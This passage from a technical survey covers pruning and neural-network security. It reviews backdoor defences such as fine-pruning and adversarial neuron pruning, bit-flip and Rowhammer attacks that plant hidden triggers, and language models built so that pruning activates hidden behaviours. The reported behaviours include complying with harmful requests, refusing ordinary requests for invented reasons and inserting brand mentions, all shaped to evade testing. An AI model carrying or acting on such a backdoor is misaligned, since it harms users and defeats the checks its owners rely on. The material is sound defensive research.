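Pruning the least active neurons removes a backdoor only if the backdoor is in those neurons. An attacker who controls the training can make the network recognise the trigger with the same neurons that it uses for clean inputs, and leave the others idle. The defender then prunes neurons that have nothing to do with the backdoor. The same neurons can handle both clean inputs and the trigger because a ReLU neuron can output any positive number, so the trigger can change how strongly neurons respond instead of which neurons respond.

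Liu and colleagues built such an attack, and pruning alone failed against it. In the face network, attack success began to fall only after accuracy on clean pictures had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, cutting attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the traffic-sign network, attack success stayed high while accuracy fell. The spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning* kept their backdoors for the same reason.

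Fine-pruning prunes a network and then fine-tunes it by retraining it briefly on clean data. Pruning deletes neurons that no clean input activates. Fine-tuning alone can miss a backdoor in these neurons because it leaves them unchanged. Pruning misses a backdoor that shares neurons with the normal task, but fine-tuning changes those neurons' weights. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
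|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it made the traffic-sign networks more accurate. The attack success rate that remained in those networks overstates the backdoor's effect, because the attacker only wanted a wrong answer, so every mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success. The explanation for why combining pruning with fine-tuning works doesn't fit every result. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, which shouldn't happen if clean faces never activate the neurons that contain the backdoor.

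### Finding sensitive neurons instead of idle ones

To find the neurons behind a backdoor, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights by $1 + \delta$ and its bias by $1 + \xi$. They chose the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$, within a size limit of $\epsilon$, that caused the most errors on clean pictures. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a normal network. Most of their errors assigned pictures to the attacker's target class, although no picture contained the trigger.

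For example, suppose the weighted inputs of a backdoor neuron add up to 2 for a clean picture and its bias is −2.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron is inactive. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the perturbation can raise the weighted sum to 2.8 and shrink the bias to −1.32, for a total of 1.48. If the neuron's outgoing weight to the target class is 10, that class's score rises by 14.8, and the network may well choose it. The perturbation therefore exposes a neuron that is inactive on clean pictures but close to its threshold and has a large effect on one class.

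Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this into a selection rule. Each neuron gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights. All the values start at 1, and the method adjusts them to minimise

$$\alpha\, L(m) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi} L(m + \delta,\ \xi),$$

where $L$ measures the errors on clean data, without the perturbation in the first term and with it in the second. Wu and Wang used $\alpha = 0.2$, so the method gave more weight to stability than to plain accuracy. They then pruned every neuron whose mask value had fallen below 0.2.

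Wu and Wang tested six attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with only 500 clean images available to the defence. They ran Liu and colleagues' version of fine-pruning.

| | Average accuracy | Average attack success | Attack success, BadNets | Attack success, Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.0% | 97.6% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% | 5.34% | 65.39% |
| ANP | 92.5% | 1.2% | 0.45% | 0.46% |

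BadNets uses a small patch as its trigger, while Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Against Blend, ANP pruned 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons (under 5%) without retraining the network.

In Wu and Wang's experiments, the choice of neurons to prune mattered more than the number. A version of their method that searched harder for the worst perturbation pruned 296 neurons, but the Blend attack still succeeded 31% of the time. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer cut attack success to 0.43%, while pruning 150 in the fully connected layer cut it only to 4.42% and reduced accuracy much more. Wu and Wang also tried plain pruning, with the same mask values but no perturbation. This removed the BadNets backdoor after pruning about 5% of the neurons, but accuracy fell significantly because some of the pruned neurons were useful for the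 network's normal task.

### What other researchers found when they repeated the tests

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, reran fine-pruning and ANP in BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences. They trained 11 networks with the BadNets backdoor, each from a different random starting point, and counted a backdoor as removed if attack success fell to 5% or less. Both methods removed it from all 11 networks. Together with Wu and Wang's test, this is fairly solid independent confirmation that fine-pruning works against BadNets, though on small colour images and not on the three original tasks.

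Fine-pruning's success doesn't extend to other triggers. Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning and two defences based on fine-tuning to 23 networks backdoored by four other attacks, one of them a version of Blend. Only one of the 69 attempts succeeded, so fine-pruning worked on at most one network, consistent with its poor result against Blend in 2021. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) reports average attack success above 40% after fine-pruning against most of ten attacks. That paper promotes a rival method, but its finding matches those of the other two groups.

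Even the BadNets result depends on how the attacker trained the network. Training schedules usually shrink the weight updates towards the end. When Xu and colleagues left out this step, fine-pruning and the same two fine-tuning defences removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 attempts, compared with 33 of 33 when they kept it.

ANP did better in the rerun, removing the backdoor from at least half of the networks for each of seven attacks. But the benchmark chooses ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real owner can't measure without knowing the trigger. According to Xu and colleagues' figures, ANP lowered the accuracy of networks with a BadNets backdoor by about 6.5 points, compared with 3.5 in Wu and Wang's own test.

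They also applied the defences to otherwise identical networks that had seen at most ten poisoned pictures and had no working backdoor. Fine-pruning lowered these networks' accuracy by 1.05 points and ANP lowered it by 2.49. With a threshold rule that never uses attack success, ANP's loss rose to 6.44 points. An owner who prunes as a precaution therefore loses accuracy even if there is no backdoor. The loss also depends on how much clean data the owner has. In a separate test on networks without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 with all of it. These figures are for overall accuracy, which *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) points out can hide changes in how well a repaired network recognises particular classes.

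Fine-tuning after pruning can also bring a backdoor back. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes pruning neurons according to an estimate of how much a trigger would change their output. Pruning alone left attack success at 70% for one attack on CIFAR-10 and at 56% for Blend on traffic signs. Fine-tuning restored accuracy but often revived the backdoor, and in one case BadNets returned to 100% attack success. Xu and colleagues saw the opposite with fine-pruning on BadNets. The two tests chose neurons differently, so fine-tuning that removes a backdoor after one kind of pruning may not do so after another.

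Pruning a large share of the neurons doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed either. *BadTime* (2025) reports tests on a network that forecasts time series such as weather data. Pruning 90% of its channels removed only 12% to 34% of the backdoor's effect, depending on the dataset. Fine-pruning removed between 20% and 98%, and removed more when the defender had more clean data. Forecasts on clean data stayed about as good in every case, so the owner couldn't have used them to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

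Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wu and Wang reran the pruning-aware attack. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Published success rates for pruning therefore often come from tests against attackers who did not plan for it.

### Backdoors that return or wait

A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger no longer works, but parts of the backdoor may remain. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tested six defences, none of which relies on pruning alone. In the repaired networks, the neurons most involved in the backdoor still responded to images containing the trigger much as they had before the repair. The researchers then used the repaired network's weights to calculate a small,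 fixed disturbance, which they added to the trigger. After one defence, an improved form of fine-tuning, this raised average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 4% to 96%.

Much of this effect may not come from backdoors. The same method reached 85% on CIFAR-10 networks that had never had a backdoor, compared with an average of 94% on the repaired networks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, it reached 40% on clean networks and 71% on repaired ones. Repaired networks do seem more vulnerable than clean ones, but an attacker who can calculate such disturbances can sometimes succeed without a backdoor.

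*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applies the same kind of test to a pruning defence. The attacker could query the repaired network without limit but couldn't see its weights. In half of the scenarios, the attacker regained a success rate of 50% or more. The pruning defence was about as vulnerable as the improved fine-tuning and slightly more vulnerable than another retraining method.

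Other attackers keep the backdoor inactive until the owner has finished testing. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that doesn't respond to its trigger until the owner makes a routine update to the model. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the backdoor activates when the owner uses unlearning to remove the influence of certain training examples. Before unlearning, attack success was low however many neurons the researchers pruned, so a defender would have found nothing to remove. After unlearning, attack success stayed high over a wide range of pruning and fell only when accuracy also fell substantially. Pruning itself can also activate a backdoor, as Egashira and colleagues showed for language models.

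### Transformers and language models

Fine-Pruning and ANP both come from research on convolutional networks, where a channel is an obvious unit to delete. Abad and colleagues compared defences on three convolutional networks and a transformer that classifies images. They didn't include Fine-Pruning or ANP, so their results are only indirect evidence about pruning.

Several of the defences tested transferred poorly from convolutional networks to the transformer. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced attack success to about 7% in a convolutional network but only to about 51% in the transformer. On MNIST, many defences kept the convolutional networks accurate but seriously reduced the transformer's accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, only one defence worked on every architecture, and it filters the training data instead of repairing the network.

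Transformer owners therefore can't rely on results from convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues also checked language models, but they call this check exploratory and base no claims on it.

### Removing a backdoor is not the same as preventing an edit

These tests measure whether a backdoor planted before pruning still works afterward, not whether a stealth attacker could edit the pruned network. Pruning could remove every trace of the backdoor and still leave a replaceable neuron in place. A backdoor could also survive because it shares neurons with the normal task, which wouldn't show that any neuron is replaceable.

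The attack that expects pruning comes closest to testing the right order, because the attacker prunes a clean network before teaching it the backdoor. About 3% of the last convolutional layer's neurons were enough for both the normal task and the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, and about 15% in the speech network. Pruning most of a layer evidently leaves a network enough capacity for hidden behaviour. But this attacker retrained the network on poisoned data and could restore neurons if the training failed. The result is therefore evidence against pruning as a defence against backdoors added by retraining, but it doesn't show whether a one-neuron edit would have gone unnoticed.

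How the owner chooses neurons also matters for a later edit. Fine-Pruning ranks neurons much as Kinas and colleagues did for compression. Kinas and colleagues pruned their language model to a target size, removing 21% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer they kept, while the backdoors in Liu and colleagues' networks survived until about 70% to 80% of a layer's neurons were gone. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but an owner who prunes only for size could easily stop too early to remove a backdoor.

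Fine-Pruning's rule helps an owner worried about later edits because it deletes the neurons an attacker could most safely overwrite. However, Liu and colleagues applied it to only one layer, and an attacker can edit another.

ANP offers much less protection of this kind. It keeps about 95% of the neurons, probably including most of the idle ones. A neuron so far below its threshold that it stays inactive on all the clean data, even when perturbed, affects neither term of the formula. Its mask value therefore stays at 1, and ANP keeps it. The neurons that ANP prunes may also remain available, because ANP sets their incoming weights to zero but keeps their biases. An attacker can write new weights there until the owner folds those biases into the next layer and deletes the empty rows.

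## Fault-injection studies of pruned networks

A single random error in the stored weights usually harms a pruned network more than the network it came from, but a pruned network also has fewer weights where errors can occur. Most of the measurements come from engineers concerned about radiation and faulty chips. Applying them to security requires some care, because an attacker can choose which weight to change.

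### Breaking a network on purpose

Memory errors can change a network's stored weights. Radiation flips bits, and worn cells get stuck at one value. Rowhammer, an attack on main memory, flips bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of cells. To study the effects of such errors, researchers change one or more stored bits in a trained network, run a set of test inputs and compare the results with the undamaged network's. Then they restore the bits and try another fault. Some researchers instead fix weights at zero to imitate cells that have permanently failed.

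They measure the damage either as lost accuracy or as the share of answers that change. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, use the relative loss after $k$ flips,

$$AR(k) = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after } k \text{ flips}}{\text{accuracy before}},$$

so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a loss of 75%.

A network with a million 32-bit weights offers 32 million possible single flips, which is too many to try. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, calculate how many they need to sample from $N$ possible faults:

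$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Here $e$ is the margin of error, $t$ depends on the confidence level, and $p$ is a guess at the share of harmful faults. For a margin of 2.5 percentage points, 95% confidence and the most cautious guess of $p = 0.5$, the required number of faults never exceeds about 1,537, however large the layer. They injected 1,550 faults into each set of parameters, or 155,000 in total.

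### Why the position of the bit matters

The usual 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit $s$, eight bits for an exponent $e$ and 23 bits for a fraction $m$ (the mantissa). Together they give the value

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{23}}\right).$$

The weight 0.75 equals $2^{-1} \times 1.5$, so its exponent field contains 126. Flipping one bit gives very different results depending on where the bit is:

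| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about $4 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.75000006 |

The highest exponent bit is the most dangerous to flip. In a weight between 0.5 and 1, flipping it raises the exponent field from 126 to 254. The effect is even worse for weights between 1 and 2, because the same flip produces NaN ("not a number"), a special code that can spread through every later calculation.

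Storing weights as integers limits the damage a single bit flip can do. Suppose a network stores its weights as signed 8-bit integers in steps of 0.01, so that 0.75 becomes 75. Flipping the highest bit subtracts 128 and gives −53, or −0.53. No single flip can change the weight by more than 1.28.

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) aimed an electromagnetic pulse at a memory chip containing the weights of four image classifiers. One pulse corrupted 6% to 8% of the bits on average in every number format they tried. The floating-point networks lost almost all their accuracy, and about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights became NaN. The integer networks kept much more of their accuracy, particularly the relatively large VGG-11.

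The same flip can also matter more in one part of a network than in another. The network in the 155,000-fault study labels each pixel of a road scene as one of six classes, such as road or sky, and its last layer has one bias per class. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a positive bias makes the bias so large that the network assigns every pixel to that class, while flipping the same bit of a negative bias means the network never chooses that class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated from the frequency of each class that such a flip would change the labels of 37% of the pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

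A flipped weight has no effect when it multiplies an activation of zero, so errors in the outgoing weights of a silent neuron are usually harmless. An error in its bias is not, because a large positive bias would make the neuron respond to every input.

### Random faults after pruning

In a companion paper, *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (December 2024), Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe pruned three versions of this network for use in vehicles. The versions differed in their activation functions. One used ReLU, and the other two used functions whose output can't exceed 1. Two rounds of channel pruning and retraining reduced the ReLU version from 31 million parameters to 0.32 million, about 1% as many, and it remained nearly as accurate.

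The researchers flipped one bit at a time and measured the share of pixels whose class changed. All three versions had higher error rates after pruning. Their explanation is that a flip in an over-parameterised network is more likely to hit an unimportant parameter. They also note that the two most heavily pruned versions became fragile the fastest.

Whether heavier pruning reduces robustness more depends on how one measures pruning. The pruned version that lost the least robustness kept 48% of its computing operations, while the others kept 24% and 30%. But it had only 1.38 million parameters left, slightly fewer than the 1.47 million in one of the versions that lost more robustness, so the number of remaining parameters can't fully explain the difference.

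The values of the surviving weights may explain part of the rest. Pruning removed channels whose parameters were mostly close to zero, which left a larger share of parameters between 1 and 2. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a parameter in that range produces NaN or something close to it, a problem specific to floating-point numbers. When the researchers converted the pruned ReLU network to integers, only the biases, which they stored with 32 bits, remained sensitive.

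In *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks*, Guillemé and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion for integer networks. They built SFI4NN, a tool that estimates sensitivity from a sample of simulated faults, and tested a network with 8-bit weights similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier. Sensitivity rose as they pruned more aggressively, which Breier and colleagues attributed to a loss of redundancy.

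In an older paper, *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues measured the effect of bit flips layer by layer. They pruned three small image classifiers until only about 10% to 12% of the weights were nonzero, then flipped one random bit in a nonzero weight and averaged the loss of accuracy over 1,000 trials. With 32-bit floating-point weights, the average loss stayed below one percentage point with or without pruning, though an average can hide a few disastrous flips among many harmless ones. With 8-bit weights, pruning made a large difference. In the last layer of CaffeNet, one of the three classifiers, a flip lowered accuracy by an average of 10.39 points before pruning and 40.50 points afterwards.

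### The dilution argument

If 1,000 of a network's million weights are critical, a random fault in one weight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a critical one. Pruning 900,000 unimportant weights raises that chance to 1 in 100, because the same 1,000 critical weights are now among only 100,000.

In this comparison, both networks receive the same number of faults. Radiation, however, strikes each memory cell at roughly the same rate, so a network with a tenth of the weights receives a tenth of the faults. Each of those faults is ten times as likely to hit a critical weight, so pruning leaves the expected number of critical failures per year unchanged at $Kq$, where $K$ is the number of critical weights and $q$ is the probability that a given weight fails in a year.

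Both 2024 papers hold the number of faults constant, and the December paper acknowledges that a smaller model may be hit less often because it occupies less of the chip. They also give every set of parameters the same number of faults, so a handful of biases counts as much as a layer with millions of weights. Real radiation would mostly hit the large layers. An average over these sets shows where a network is sensitive, but not how often a random fault would disturb it.

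Figures from Ribes and colleagues show how much the choice matters. Their pruned CaffeNet kept 11.7% of its weights. If faults strike every stored weight at the same rate and each layer kept about that share, one fault in an original layer corresponds to 0.117 faults in the pruned layer. The last column includes this adjustment but leaves out errors in the extra numbers that record the positions of the remaining weights.

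| Layer of CaffeNet, 8-bit weights | Loss per fault, unpruned | Loss per fault, pruned | Pruned, at an equal rate per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 0.36 | 4.66 | 0.55 |
| Second convolutional | 7.31 | 14.91 | 1.74 |
| Third convolutional | 7.31 | 13.15 | 1.54 |
| Last, fully connected | 10.39 | 40.50 | 4.74 |

Pruning makes every layer more fragile per fault, but it makes three of the four layers safer when faults occur at an equal rate per weight. The choice between these two measures probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues mention an earlier study that found pruning improves resilience and attributed this to the pruned model taking up less space and running for less time.

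In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) held the rate constant. They trained a network with three convolutional layers to recognise handwritten digits and to resist altered pictures. After pruning between 20% and 80% of the weights by magnitude and retraining, they set a share of the remaining weights, chosen at random, to zero. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures, with the standard deviation over five runs.

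| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty | Those faults as a share of the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 32% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 24% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 16% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 8% |

Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults. That seems right at a constant fault rate, though the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With only five runs, the average for the unpruned network has a standard error of about 14 points, so even the 23-point gap between it and the best result could be due to chance. At 80% faults, every network performed about as well as random guessing.

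In the same table, the most heavily pruned network lost more accuracy per fault than the unpruned one. It lost 26 points, while the unpruned network lost 28 after five times as many faults. The result is therefore compatible with those of the other studies. The faults were also mild, since setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own size, while flipping a bit can change it by $10^{38}$.

All this assumes that pruned weights are removed from memory. If the owner keeps them as zeros in a dense file, bit flips can hit them too, and whether that matters depends on the number format. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the worst single flip turns a zero into 2, but it can turn a small weight such as 0.01 into about $3 \times 10^{36}$. Unstructured pruning in a dense floating-point file should therefore make random flips less dangerous, because it replaces many small weights with zeros.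 In 8-bit integers this advantage disappears, because flipping the highest bit moves any weight, including a zero, by 128 steps.

### An attacker who picks the weight

Having many harmless weights does not protect a network from an attacker who can identify the critical ones, which are present both before and after pruning. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, estimated the damage from flipping the sign bit of each 8-bit integer weight in ResNet-18. The most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total estimated damage, and the most sensitive weight was at least 10,000 times as damaging as the median one. They conclude that a model's tolerance depends on how many weights are sensitive enough for a flip to do harm, not on the model's size.

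Galil and colleagues found that a few chosen sign-bit flips can do far more damage than many random ones. In many of the 48 image classifiers they examined, flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently lower accuracy, but two chosen flips lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 99.8%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model, two flips reduced accuracy from 78% to zero. The simplest version of their attack needs only write access to the weights; it doesn't use any data or run the network.

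One attack is based on the idea behind magnitude pruning. If deleting small weights does little harm, reversing the signs of large ones should do a lot. But a weight's position also matters. ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, lost 0.39% of its accuracy after five sign flips among the largest weights in the whole network, but 99.8% after five in the first ten layers, because errors in early layers affect every layer after them.

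Magnitude pruning keeps the large weights that this attack targets. In the four-neuron layer used earlier to illustrate pruning, neuron A had the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When every input is 1, it outputs 1.7. Reversing the sign of its largest weight lowers the total to −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0. After pruning, only the weights 0.9 and 0.7 remain, and the neuron outputs 1.6. The same sign flip lowers the total to −0.2, so the neuron again outputs 0.

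In integer networks, flipping the sign bit moves every weight in a layer by the same amount, so large weights no longer stand out as targets. The effect of a flip depends instead on how strongly the weight influences the output. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe earlier work in which the weights most sensitive to chosen flips in integer networks were those close to zero, because they moved the furthest relative to their size. Pruned weights left in a dense integer file could therefore be good targets, which a sparse format would prevent. The earlier work also found that larger networks resisted chosen flips better and that pruning did not improve resistance.

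Pruning may still help an owner by reducing the overhead of other protection. Error-correcting codes can repair flipped bits, but according to Rahaman and Bhunia, covering every weight takes 12% to 20% of the model's memory. A smaller model needs less memory for these codes. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (2024) combines protection with pruning that takes each parameter's vulnerability into account, and its protected networks ran up to 24% faster when pruned. Guillemé and colleagues report that protecting their networks selectively improved resilience by 96%, with much less overhead than keeping three copies of everything.

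Selective protection works only if few weights are critical. When Rahaman and Bhunia protected the most sensitive 1% of weights in a normally trained ResNet-18, an attacker who searched for the most damaging unprotected bits still reduced the network to guessing within 300 bit flips. They then retrained the network with a penalty on sensitive weights. With the same protection, the retrained network survived 300 flips in all three training runs, and in two of them it was still 94% accurate after 500. An owner can therefore make an attacker's chosen flips less harmful, but the gain came from changing how sensitivity was distributed over the weights, which magnitude pruning doesn't attempt.

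### One flip that plants a hidden behaviour

Unlike a saboteur, who wants the network to fail, a stealth attacker needs it to keep working. Planting a hidden behaviour used to take many simultaneous bit flips, which are hard to produce in practice.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of bit flips to one in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. Their attack, OneFlip, works on networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. The attacker can read the weights, has a few ordinary inputs, and runs a program on the same machine as the victim's network. Across four image datasets and several architectures, including a transformer, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer for an average of 99.6% of pictures containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on networks with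 integer weights, with an average success rate of 98.9%.

The table of flips for the weight 0.75 suggests that this is difficult because some flips wreck the network and others change almost nothing, while the attacker needs a change in between. Li and colleagues solve this by choosing the weight first and then designing a trigger to fit it. For example, if a flip raises a weight by 0.75 and the weight's input is 0.2 for an ordinary picture, the neuron's total rises by only 0.15. A trigger that drives the input up to 20 raises the total by 15.

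Tyukin and colleagues' replacement attack needed a neuron the network could do without. OneFlip doesn't, because it leaves the neuron in place and changes one of its weights. In this it resembles the additive edits of Sutton and colleagues, although it alters far less. Removing idle neurons therefore doesn't remove what OneFlip depends on. It might run short of suitable weights in a very heavily pruned network, but it needs only one, and magnitude pruning keeps the weights with the most influence for their input.

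### Would a fragile network give the attacker away?

An owner might welcome some fragility in a pruned network, because carelessly overwriting a neuron should noticeably change the network's answers. Tyukin and colleagues sometimes saw such changes when a narrow layer lost a neuron.

Fragility does little to help an owner detect sabotage, because the damage is meant to be large and the owner will notice it in any network. Even so, Galil and colleagues point out that a victim may see performance collapse and still be unable to trace it to two altered bits. Fragility also does the owner little harm here, because an attacker who can ruin an unpruned ResNet-50 with two bit flips hardly needs a weaker network.

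Detecting hidden behaviour would be valuable, but it looks difficult because the loss in accuracy is so small. A loss of 0.06% is six correct answers per 10,000 pictures, or an average net change of less than one on a validation set of 1,000. Even if pruning made a typical edit ten times as disruptive, the loss would be about six correct answers per 1,000 pictures, which the owner could easily miss without checking every answer.

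Fault-injection studies also average over random faults, but an attacker can test several edits and keep the least disruptive. Defenders could rely on fragility to detect tampering only if nearly every possible edit caused visible damage, and none of these studies measures that.

Rowhammer changes the copy of the network in working memory, possibly long after the owner has tested it, but leaves the file on disk intact. To detect the change, the owner would have to regularly rerun the validation inputs or compare the weights in memory with a fingerprint of the original.

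### Pruning and altered inputs

Owners may also come across claims that pruning makes networks "robust". These usually refer to resistance to adversarial examples (altered inputs), and studies of that resistance have conflicting results. Dangarikar and Merkel summarise several. In one, magnitude pruning preserved ordinary accuracy, but heavy pruning substantially reduced resistance to altered inputs. In another, removing whole structures from normally trained networks improved resistance so much that it rivalled training designed to provide it. A third also found that sparser networks were more resistant, and some researchers report that resistance improves up to a certain level of pruning and then declines. Merkle and colleagues concluded in 2021 that networks can be both pruned and resistant at favourable compression rates.

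The studies differ in what they prune, when they prune it and how they train the network, so pruning may have no general effect. It had hardly any in Dangarikar and Merkel's 2026 experiment. They altered each picture in 40 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error, and limited the total change to any pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without weight faults, the unpruned network classified 91.2% of these pictures correctly, and the pruned networks classified between 89.6% and 92.3% correctly. However, the task was easy, and all of these networks had been trained on altered pictures.

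Their comparison between training methods is more useful for understanding tampering. Training on altered pictures made the network better at resisting them but worse at coping with faulty weights. It lost accuracy at lower fault rates than a normally trained network, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. The researchers suggest, but don't claim to have confirmed, that this training produces a finely placed boundary between classes, which faults then shift.

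Arithmetic gives a simple reason why the two can part. If an attacker may change each input to a neuron by at most $\varepsilon$, the neuron's total changes by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, altered inputs can change neuron A's total by up to 0.57 before pruning and 0.48 afterwards, so pruning makes it slightly less sensitive to them. Reversing the sign of the neuron's largest weight changes the total by 1.8 both before and after pruning.

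Tampering can make a network perfectly resistant to altered inputs. After a bit flip made one of the final biases enormous, the road-scene network gave every pixel the same label, so no change to the picture could alter its output.

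## Language models pruned before deployment

An attacker can publish a language model with a hidden behaviour that appears only after someone prunes the model. Egashira and colleagues built such models in October 2025. A user can download one, test it, find nothing wrong, and then prune it into a model that behaves very differently.

### Why a predictable rule can act as a trigger

An attacker can estimate the importance scores of a model's weights before releasing it, and so predict which ones pruning will delete. They can then put a hidden behaviour in weights that will survive, and suppress it with weights that pruning will delete.

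Suppose a neuron triggers the hidden behaviour whenever its output is positive. It has two large weights, 0.5 and 0.4, and ten small weights of −0.1 each. If every input is 1, the total is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the behaviour stays off. Magnitude pruning deletes the ten small weights, so the neuron outputs 0.9 and triggers the behaviour.

In a real model, training spreads this balance over a huge number of weights. Egashira and colleagues trained the behaviour into the higher-scoring half of the weights, then trained the lowest-scoring 1% or 5% to suppress it. They estimated the scores with Wanda alone, because the common pruning methods largely agree on which weights matter least. In most cases, the user's pruning deleted more than 99% of the suppressing weights.

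This contradicts the argument that pruning protects a model. Pruning removes the weights that keep the model harmless, because they look redundant, and leaves the ones the attack uses.

Other researchers had already built image classifiers with backdoors activated by pruning in 2021. In 2024, Egashira, Vero and colleagues used quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, as the trigger in language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*.

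### Five models and three hidden behaviours

In the 2025 study, the user runs the model with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. vLLM supports magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. The attacker knows that the user runs vLLM and which pruning methods it supports, but not which method, sparsity or calibration data the user will choose.

The researchers attacked 7- to 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They gave each model one of three hidden behaviours: complying with harmful requests (a "jailbreak"), refusing ordinary requests for invented reasons, or mentioning McDonald's. They then pruned each attacked model in seven ways. The table gives the average success rate over the five models, calculated from the individual results.

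| Pruning | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses ordinary requests | Mentions the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 93% | 95% | 82% |
| Wanda, 20% | 92% | 93% | 51% |
| Wanda, 50% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 74% | 86% | 83% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 64% | 60% | 10% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 74% | 75% | 34% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 45% | 37% | 14% |

Light pruning does not prevent the attack, because the weights that suppress it have some of the lowest scores and are among the first removed. Mentioning the brand name was the only behaviour that depended strongly on sparsity. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the models learned this behaviour superficially because it was new to them.

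SparseGPT activated the attacks less reliably, probably because it adjusts the surviving weights to reproduce the unpruned model's activations. Its 2:4 version also left about 7% of the suppressing weights in place. Larger models were not clearly safer. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Wanda at 50% sparsity activated each of the three behaviours more than 90% of the time, although SparseGPT was often less effective at activating them than in the smaller models.

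Before pruning, an attacked model could look safer than the original, as with Mistral, where the attacked model complied with 6.7% of harmful requests and the original with 43.7%. General benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the attack after pruning either. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, the Qwen model with the hidden jailbreak averaged 55.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for an unattacked Qwen model pruned the same way.

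### Defences that depend on knowing the attack

The attacker estimated scores from one general text dataset, and the user calibrated the pruning with another. Egashira and colleagues also calibrated with mathematics problems and with reasoning tasks. With Wanda, all three attacks on Qwen still succeeded more than 70% of the time. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, calibrating with the reasoning tasks reduced unwanted refusals from 68% to 28%, but 28% is still a serious fault.

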